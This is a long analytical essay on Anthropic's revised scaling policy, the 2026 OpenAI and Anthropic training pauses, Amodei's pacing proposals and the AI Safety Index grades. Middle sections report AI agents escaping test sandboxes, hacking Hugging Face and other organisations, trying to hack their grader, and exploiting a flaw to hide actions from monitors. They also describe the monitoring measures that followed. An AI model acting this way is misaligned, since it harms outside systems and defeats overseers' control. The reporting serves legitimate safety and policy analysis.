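The next level's requirements looked much harder to meet. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, wrote in the personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people generally took the old policy to require protecting model weights against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be similar.

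Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the pause commitment and divided the company's safety measures into two lists. One contains measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, including keeping its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The other contains measures it thinks the whole industry should take, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic moved security against state-backed attackers to the industry list. It also moved controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing its most capable models, although Amodei had named AI companies as a threat a month earlier.

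Anthropic added three main instruments in place of the old commitment:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, such as finding unconventional ways to secure its systems and keeping complete records of AI development that AI can search for suspicious behaviour. The goals are not binding. Anthropic grades its own progress and promises to try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it.
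- A Risk Report every three to six months assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk, and admit when the risk is significant even if its own contribution to the industry's total is small.
- External review gives an outside expert without financial ties to Anthropic a nearly complete copy of a Risk Report and asks for public comments within 30 days. It is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions.

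The new rules are stricter in one respect. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Under the 2024 policy, the company only had to inform them of such decisions.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in use. But they found that the new transparency measures still relied mostly on the company's own reporting. They thought Anthropic could easily have made more unconditional promises, for instance on staffing for the roadmap. They also noted that the policy no longer mentioned cyber operations, which the old one had listed for assessment. In January Amodei had considered cyberattacks less likely than biological attacks to kill people, but by September he feared that AI agents might take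 over the internet.

Anthropic issued four more versions of the policy by July. It redefined the threshold for automated AI research and changed the one for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Under the February version, a model reached the weapons threshold if it could significantly help a capable group cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires only damage comparable to that of COVID-19. However, the model must now replace expertise that perhaps only a few hundred people in the world have, which is a more exact and probably more demanding test of ability. The company did not restore the pause commitment.

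### The conditions on competitors

An appendix to version 3.0 contains the remaining promises to delay. They depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors:

| Situation | What must be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
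| Competitors are careful | It has strong evidence that all competitors who have, or will soon have, a highly capable frontier model can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction for its own such models, as far as it can tell, and to delay development and deployment until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard reduces the main risks significantly more than its own, and could introduce it at similar or lower effort or cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed that standard, though not necessarily to delay |

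"Highly capable" means a model has reached the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic so far tests only for AI research. The ability to help make a new biological weapon would therefore not be enough to trigger a delay.

The table also leaves out the situation Amodei described in his essay. If even one careless rival is level with Anthropic, then Anthropic has no lead and not all of its competitors are careful, so neither of its promises to delay applies.

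### Whether a lone pause would make things worse

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged in February that this situation "has not yet arisen", and repeated the sentence in July. It therefore gave up the pause commitment because of a situation it expected, before any rival had forced the choice on it.

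The argument is weakest for a company with a clear lead. If Anthropic is nine months ahead and needs six months to finish its safeguards, it can pause for six months and still be first. Anthropic accepts this and promises to delay in that situation. But if the safeguards need two years, the promise ends once the lead is gone, with most of the work unfinished. Amodei's belief that others would build powerful AI nearly as fast also implies that significant leads will be rare.

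When companies are close together, whether pausing is safer depends on how much influence a careful company has over a careless one. Suppose Anthropic's model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if the company goes ahead with partial safeguards, and a rival's model has a 10 per cent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 14.5 per cent. If Anthropic pauses until its own risk is 1 per cent, the total falls to 10.9 per cent. Going ahead is then safer only if Anthropic, by staying at the front, cuts the rival's risk from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent or less through research, example or political influence.

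That is a large effect, and Anthropic gives no estimate of it. There is some evidence that Anthropic influences others, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and governments later drew on them for legislation. But Anthropic gained that influence by publishing a strict policy. A company that relaxes its policy to stay in the race may lose some of the influence that is supposed to justify staying. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

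Williams and Freund also thought a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. A Risk Report with the same conclusion would attract less attention, particularly if the company kept selling the model. Karnofsky had already argued that people will think a company is crying wolf if it pauses when it can't show that the risk is high. He accepted that a pause to sound the alarm might one day be the best option, but did not want to be bound to it.

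Anthropic calls the race a collective action problem, in which each developer would act more safely if the others did. Karnofsky disagrees with his company and does not see it as a coordination problem. If he is right, promises that depend on rivals' good behaviour will seldom take effect. If Anthropic is right, Williams and Freund's criticism applies, because a company that considers binding rules the only solution should campaign for them harder than Anthropic had by early 2026.

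### What people knew in 2023

The people who designed these policies saw the problem from the start. Karnofsky had worked with METR on the basic idea in 2023, and METR's introduction addressed what would happen if cautious companies slowed down while others rushed ahead. It proposed an escape clause under which a company could carry on if it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, but should tell its staff, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

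Anthropic's first policy had a much narrower exception. Williams and Freund quote its example of an "extreme emergency", in which a clearly bad actor was so reckless that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic did not extend the exception to careless rivals in general until the 2024 version. It could therefore have foreseen the pressure from competitors in 2023, but its first policy made little allowance for it.

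Karnofsky's better defence is that he misjudged the evidence and the politics. He had imagined that models would cross a recognisable line into being dangerous, early enough for companies to stop and clearly enough to persuade governments. Instead there was a long period in which nobody could show whether the risk was low or high. He also wrote that a voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals.

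Others at Anthropic gave a different impression. In the essay *RSPs are pauses done right*, one of its researchers recommended such policies to supporters of a pause. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalled that in almost every conversation, staff had called the policy an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he had found consistent, though another commenter disputed that. By February 2026, Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year. This timing implies that Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite, already wanted to drop the old commitment when Anthropic restated it in May 2025.

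Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treated the change as a question of trust, since Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. In a comment quoted under the same piece, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, asked people to remember that he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader there asked where he had said so beforehand. "Empty" is too strong in any case, because the policy did change what Anthropic did.

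### How much a conditional promise constrains

Karnofsky says the old policy led Anthropic to build defences against misuse that it would not otherwise have built. Researchers gave priority to filters against weapons requests because the policy demanded them, and many departments had to cooperate to make the filters work in products. Fear of embarrassment over missing a published standard was enough to motivate staff without a pause, and the new roadmap relies on the same motive.

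The promise to pause also put pressure on the people assessing a model to find it safe, because finding it dangerous would stop the business. Karnofsky saw this pressure at Anthropic, and Williams and Freund gave it as a reason for preferring the new policy. In their view, a company that kept the commitment and then used its escape clause would have been tempted to understate how much danger it was adding, and openly dropping the promise was better than either doing this or falling behind. Outside assessors could have reduced the pressure without removing the promise, but Anthropic found no established organisations for this work and required outside review only in narrow circumstances.

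Both the old and new policies allow for careless rivals. Anthropic was previously supposed to stop unless it could point to such a rival, but it may now continue unless it has clear evidence of its own lead or strong evidence that its competitors are careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, and in those cases the default has changed from stopping to continuing.

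Anthropic kept its promise at ASL-3, where the requirements were manageable, but withdrew it before the harder ones took effect, writing that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". The approach of powerful AI was part of the reason. With ten years to prepare, Anthropic might have built security against state-backed attackers without pausing, but its leaders thought they might have two. As their forecast shortened, the company became more likely to have to pause, and it gave up the commitment in the first year in which Amodei had said powerful AI might arrive.

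## The company pauses of 2026 and Amodei's proposals to slow AI development

OpenAI paused some of its training less than six months after Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, and Anthropic later postponed a training run. Amodei had called a substantial slowdown untenable in January, but by the end of November he wanted the law to limit how fast AI is developed.

### From a call for binding rules to an attack by AI agents

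In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices were no longer enough. In January he had wanted stronger evidence of danger before asking for more than disclosure. He thought Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had disrupted cybersecurity, now provided that evidence.

Amodei modelled his proposal on aircraft regulation. Independent testers would examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei thought AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need stricter rules, but he did not want to write those rules yet.

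Amodei wanted lighter regulation for medicine. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulators, and he expected AI to produce more promising candidates than they could handle. He suggested, for example, that regulators prepare to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests. Quicker approval for AI discoveries fits well with strict rules for the models themselves. But in 2024 he had blamed slow trials mostly on weak drugs, and he now put more of the blame on regulators, so his medical forecast depends more on political reform than it first appeared to.

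In mid-July an agent built on two OpenAI models left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. It was trying to meet the goal of a cybersecurity test, according to The Standard's *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing*. OpenAI had often run several evaluations at once, and its employees struggled to keep up with the data. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

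More than 1,000 technology industry employees then signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown, ARY News reported in *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). The July letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes that request and defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of ability. The AI Futures Project is a group of forecasters that includes Eli Lifland.

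### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company had come to that conclusion the night before. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet tighter security requirements.

Eleven days later, the company disclosed a wider slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes it to the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives scores. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

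| When | What stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | OpenAI: use of its most advanced models in research clusters, where they could run code or reach the internet | Case by case, after checks |
| By mid-August, for two weeks | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | By 18 August, under tighter controls |
| From 7 August | OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | As staff moved it to secure environments |
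| Until late August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| September, for 11 days | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 1 October |
| From November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Planned for January 2027 |

OpenAI reported that its August measures required substantial engineering work and delayed its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). New monitors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. This monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power used for the monitored models. OpenAI aimed for an alert within 30 minutes of a suspicion. Staff who receive a serious alert then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

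These measures did not prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described the pause as the company's second in three months and linked it to a different problem, agents that had probed government websites.

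Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This time the models had no internet access.

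In an external pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards in its products, but they had not verified this when The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on the disclosure in October.

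Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a release costs a company sales, but does not by itself stop it from using the model for research.

### Whether the frameworks required the pauses

OpenAI's framework influenced its decision about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold. But OpenAI acted in August because it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, and it did not give Astra that rating until 1 September. Acting before then was more cautious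 than the rule as written.

The other pauses depended more on judgement. OpenAI later wrote that it had stopped training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems, and the September pause followed another escape. The framework sets thresholds for what a model can do, but both escapes were failures of containment. Altman explained the August decision by saying that OpenAI had always promised to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". That promise lets the company decide when to stop and when it has done enough to restart.

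In mid-August, Anthropic held that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the end of that month, however, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended some riskier training environments for several weeks.

Amodei described the delay he announced in November as a choice "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and no incident had caused it. In its current policy, Anthropic promises a delay mainly if it has a clear lead or all its competitors are careful, and Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic therefore did more than its policy was likely to require, which is to its credit, but it could reverse the decision without breaking a promise.

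### The September essay

On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he repeated that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years but wrote that companies must improve AI more slowly. He thought these aims were compatible because he expected progress to "still seem fast" after a slowdown. But Amodei's own father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If his medical forecast is right, a slowdown that postpones cures by a year means that other families will lose someone in the same way.

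Amodei had changed his mind because AI research had accelerated since the summer and because of the Hugging Face attack, in which a group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. He argued that the damage had been small because the agents' abilities were limited, and that equally misaligned but more capable agents could cause a catastrophe. He asked every company to behave as if the incident had happened to it. Similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic had come partly from faulty training environments that the company had failed to filter out, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

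Neither reason came from interpretability, which he had expected in 2025 to supply the evidence for slowing down.

Amodei still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This argument is good for alignment research but weaker for other preparations. In 2023, companies could have improved the security of their models' weights, and legislators could have begun work on laws that Amodei says may take several years to pass. One of his main reasons for delaying a training run in November was to improve the security of Anthropic's weights.

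His plan had three steps:

1. Companies take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. At Anthropic they would have desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff. The company could remove sensitive information from their reports but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors may not be allowed to make such agreements under American law, so they would need an exemption from antitrust rules.
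3. Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments and find ways to check compliance. Amodei suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and compared it to the Cold War treaties that limited nuclear missiles. He considered it barely achievable.

Anthropic immediately committed to the embedded evaluators, but not to slowing down alone. Infobae called the commitment serious but noted that it only lets others check what Anthropic does. That is fair, although any agreement to slow down would need such checks, because no company would trust a rival's word about training runs it can't see.

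### Support from rivals and resistance from governments

Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, expressed support soon after the essay appeared. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Hassabis had warned of a race to the bottom in June, so his support was no surprise. Zuckerberg rejected coordination.

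President Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Altman replied indirectly that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

The Chinese objection has some basis in Amodei's plan, which combines an offer of cooperation with continued restrictions on chip sales to China. Those restrictions may be necessary to keep an American lead, but they give China reason to suspect that a slowdown would serve the United States.

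The resistance eased a little over the autumn. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. He also noted that a White House accord with AI companies recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators. Neither step limited the pace of development.

### The five principles of November

Amodei published the second part of his essay on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarised the five principles he proposed for laws covering companies at or near the frontier of AI:

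1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. They publish serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or testers it licenses, examines the models. The authorities can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. An agency can extend the wait.
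5. The authorities can block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of ability if safety and security have not improved to match.

In June, Amodei had asked for a power to block releases. He now wanted that power to cover training and internal use too, which matters because automated AI research takes place inside the companies, often months before the public sees a model.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model would build its successor, which would build another, without human involvement or understanding. Amodei wrote that AI could not yet do this but might soon, and that no company should let it. He did not want to ban every use of AI in AI research, since companies have used models for years for mundane work such as writing code to filter data. The wait separates such work from full recursive self-improvement by giving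 people time to study a new model before it helps make the next one. He compared the wait to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay.

Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also insisted that companies that obey the rules should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

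### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. The company wanted to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment first, and promised to wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the delay, but by no means all, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

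Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had fixed more than 18,000 security problems and now required its most sensitive models to run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access.

Anthropic began a shorter version of the waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety and security research if they judge it safe for internal use. This exemption is sensible because the wait is supposed to give safety research time to catch up. But it leaves Anthropic to decide which research counts as safety research, and some projects will be hard to classify. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes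 it both safer and more useful.

In their own proposal of the same day, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control (quoted in Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The proposal built on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted companies to agree on common measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements needed at each stage. Amodei's fifth principle is similar. His waiting period differs because it ends after a set time unless an agency extends it, even if the safety work has not succeeded.

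### How much time the measures would gain

The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of these measures the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported how far each would push back dangerous milestones in the group's model of AI progress:

| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
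| Wait of 60 to 90 days | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, kept throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Wait of 14 days, kept throughout | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

The six-week delay has so little effect in the model because other research continues. If Anthropic's staff spend those weeks finding better training methods, the AI system they start training in January will be better than the one they would have started in November. They mainly lose the use of the November system in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true delay to AI progress is slightly longer than the model's estimate.

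With a 14-day waiting period, the best model researchers can use is always the one they would otherwise have had two weeks earlier. This disadvantage grows as progress speeds up, because models two weeks apart then differ more in ability. That probably explains why the later milestone moves by about twice as much as the earlier one.

Amodei called the six-week training delay "substantial", and it may be for a company whose rivals are only a few months behind. But Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI will arrive, and a company can lose a good part of its lead without changing that date much.

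The estimates are very uncertain. Each is the middle of a wide range of outcomes, and nobody has observed the automation of AI research that the model describes. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumed, generously by his own account, that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models, so a company might escape the wait by improving its models in many small steps. But an agency could also extend the wait well beyond 90 days, which the estimates don't include.

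Amodei hopes to gain one or two extra years. The two-month waiting period would provide only between a twelfth and a sixth of that, at least until full automation. Most of the rest would have to come from the fifth principle, which lets the authorities stop a model for as long as its safeguards fall short.

The AI Futures Project trusts that principle least. It requires someone to judge whether a particular model's safeguards are good enough, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment can't yet settle disputes about that. He still wants governments to have the power to block models, because he trusts the companies' judgement even less. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes his colleagues Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, who fear that dangerous work would continue "with a stamp of approval".

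The group would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure a model's intentions. But a cap doesn't distinguish careful companies from careless ones, and better algorithms would let companies achieve more with the same number of chips.

### Pacing or an international pause

Lifland welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction and supported mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. But he disagreed with the larger plan. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Under his plan, governments would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly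 as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that a pause would delay great benefits, and that developers can make AI safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that one or two extra years would help a great deal. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, even if AI speeds up safety research. Neither has much evidence. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei asserts his optimism without arguing for it, and Lifland, in his reply, offers a judgement about the state of the field rather than a calculation.

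The disagreement matters because, according to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If they slowed down while Chinese companies kept their pace, they would lose that lead within about a year, and Amodei hopes to gain at least that much time. He would extend the lead by tightening the limits on China's access to chips. But if alignment takes five years, a lead of about a year is too short, and only an agreement with China would give researchers the time they need.

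Pausing first, as Lifland proposes, is also risky because the months of negotiation would use up part of the lead. If the talks failed, American companies would have less room to go slowly. His plan is better if China can be persuaded or if safety work takes many years, while Amodei's is better if China will not agree and a year or two is enough. If China will not agree and the work takes many years, neither plan gains enough time unless the United States can slow China down by other means.

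Critics outside the forecasting debate also wanted stronger measures. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, objected that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules.

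### The suspicion about the share offering

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly at a valuation of two trillion dollars. Alberto reported that some readers saw Amodei's essay as marketing for the sale. Claims that a product is dangerously powerful can attract investors as well as regulators. Anthropic began trading on 19 November and raised about 81 billion dollars, the largest such offering on record. Amodei published his second essay eleven days later.

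Shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, had imagined a forced pause costing the company perhaps two billion dollars in value a day. Investors apparently did not expect a six-week delay to be so costly. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, pointed out that funds tracking a major share index had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay.

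Tech Trenches' stronger complaint was that the slowdown is hard to verify. The only evidence that Anthropic ever planned to start pretraining in November comes from its own documents, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are ready. It also released new Claude models on 22 September and 9 November, so the slowdown mostly affected a training run that customers could not see and the general release of some newer models. OpenAI's August pause is similarly hard to verify, because the company did not answer reporters who asked for its start date. Embedded evaluators could eventually confirm such dates.

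The delay itself was probably real. In its share prospectus on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed a postponement of "more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. Tech Trenches accepted that there had been some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow it compared with its competitors, a warning unlikely to attract buyers. The second essay could not have helped to sell the shares, because the offering was already complete.

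Anthropic has a commercial interest in Amodei's proposal, because its rivals would gain on it if it waited 90 days alone but not if the law made them wait too. The wait would also slow Anthropic, since METR found that AI now accounts for much of the speedup in its progress. A sincere company could make the same proposal, because it would need its rivals to slow down too in order to do so safely.

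Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of its intentions than the date of an essay. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, called Amodei's principles sensible but objected that the company had so far backed only one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, that bill, an industry draft from October, would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei had written that states should be free to go further and that the authorities should be able to stop training itself. He promised to treat laws based on his five principles as one of his top priorities as chief executive, but Bullock predicted that Anthropic would oppose such laws in practice.

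## Whether critics see consistency or tension

By the end of November 2026, Amodei and Altman were both asking for limits on AI while still expecting enormous benefits from it. Their critics disagree about whether these positions are consistent. The most systematic comparison of the companies' ambitions with their safety plans is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that Tegmark leads.

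### How the index grades companies

The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gather evidence from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports, and send each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then give grades from A to F in the domains they know best. Each expert decides how to weight the indicators, and the institute averages the grades. The panel includes Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

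In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the existential safety domain bears most directly on the companies' forecasts. Graders look at a company's strategy for AI that matches or exceeds human ability, its monitoring of models used by its own staff, its published safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Because many of the companies expect AGI within two to five years, the institute thinks they should already have research plans "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems". The first column of grades below comes from this index.

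| Company | Existential safety, July 2025 | Existential safety, July 2026 | Forecast by its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D | D+ | Powerful AI possibly in 2026 or 2027 |
| OpenAI | F | D+ | Superintelligence "close" in June 2025; an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Google DeepMind | D- | D | AGI between 2030 and 2035 |
| Meta | F | F | Superintelligence in use "in the next few years", as of August 2026 |

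Musk's company xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai got an F both times. The institute did not grade Alibaba Cloud or the French company Mistral in July 2025, but gave each an F in 2026. The Independent reported that no company scored above a D in this domain in the December 2025 edition.

One reviewer in 2025 called the mismatch "deeply disturbing" and wrote that no company had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for keeping human-level AI safe. A year later, none of the nine companies had published a numerical limit on the chance that control or alignment would fail. The three highest-scoring companies beat the rest mainly on their research and their support of outsiders. The index counts 46 relevant safety publications by Anthropic between 2023 and May 2026, 40 by Google DeepMind, 28 by OpenAI, nine by Meta, four by Alibaba and none by the other four.

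A company can get a low grade even if it has a plan. The index summarises the plan by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind in some detail, yet reports finding "no explicit strategy" for how the company will ensure control or alignment. Shah and colleagues can't show how to "ensure" either one because they list open problems they can't yet solve, as would any honest plan written today. A grade of D therefore reflects the state of the science as well as the company's effort.

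OpenAI's rise from F to D+ is also hard to interpret. Between the two grades, it described a system that monitors its internal coding agents, including their written reasoning, and promised $7.5 million to an independent fund for alignment research. But two of the six graders from July 2025 had left by July 2026, and three new ones had joined. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from OpenAI's actions and how much from the change in graders.

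The panel also criticised the companies' research methods. One reviewer objected to relying mainly on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". The objection is fair when a company finds a fault and releases the model anyway, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but detection helps with prevention if the company is willing to hold a model back. Another reviewer argued that alignment is inadequate as a main strategy because some of the worst harms so far, including suicides, came from chatbots that were too eager to please. A model that agrees with a suicidal user is doing what the user seems to want at that moment, but it would fail Altman's stricter definition of alignment, which concerns what people really want in the long term.

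### Mistral's objection and the institute's own position

Mistral, which came last overall in 2026, said the index did not suit how it develops AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so customers decide how to adapt the models and which controls to add. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral also said it is risky for a handful of companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everybody else.

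Mistral is right that it can't monitor a model running on somebody else's computers. It could still test the model before publishing the weights and announce which results would stop it from publishing. Those tests matter more for Mistral than for its rivals, because nobody can recall published weights. Mistral has signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit, in which companies pledged to develop safety frameworks, but has not published one. Tegmark also told the news agency AFP that the institute had contacted the company "many, many times" without getting an answer to its questionnaire.

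Mistral has a better defence because its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, rejects the pursuit of AGI as a "pseudo-religious endeavor". If a company does not expect AGI, its lack of a plan for AGI is consistent with its forecast. Unlike Meta's F, which reflects a gap between Meta's own statements, Mistral's therefore reflects a disagreement with the institute about the future. Mistral's forecast may still be wrong, in which case its consistency will not protect anyone.

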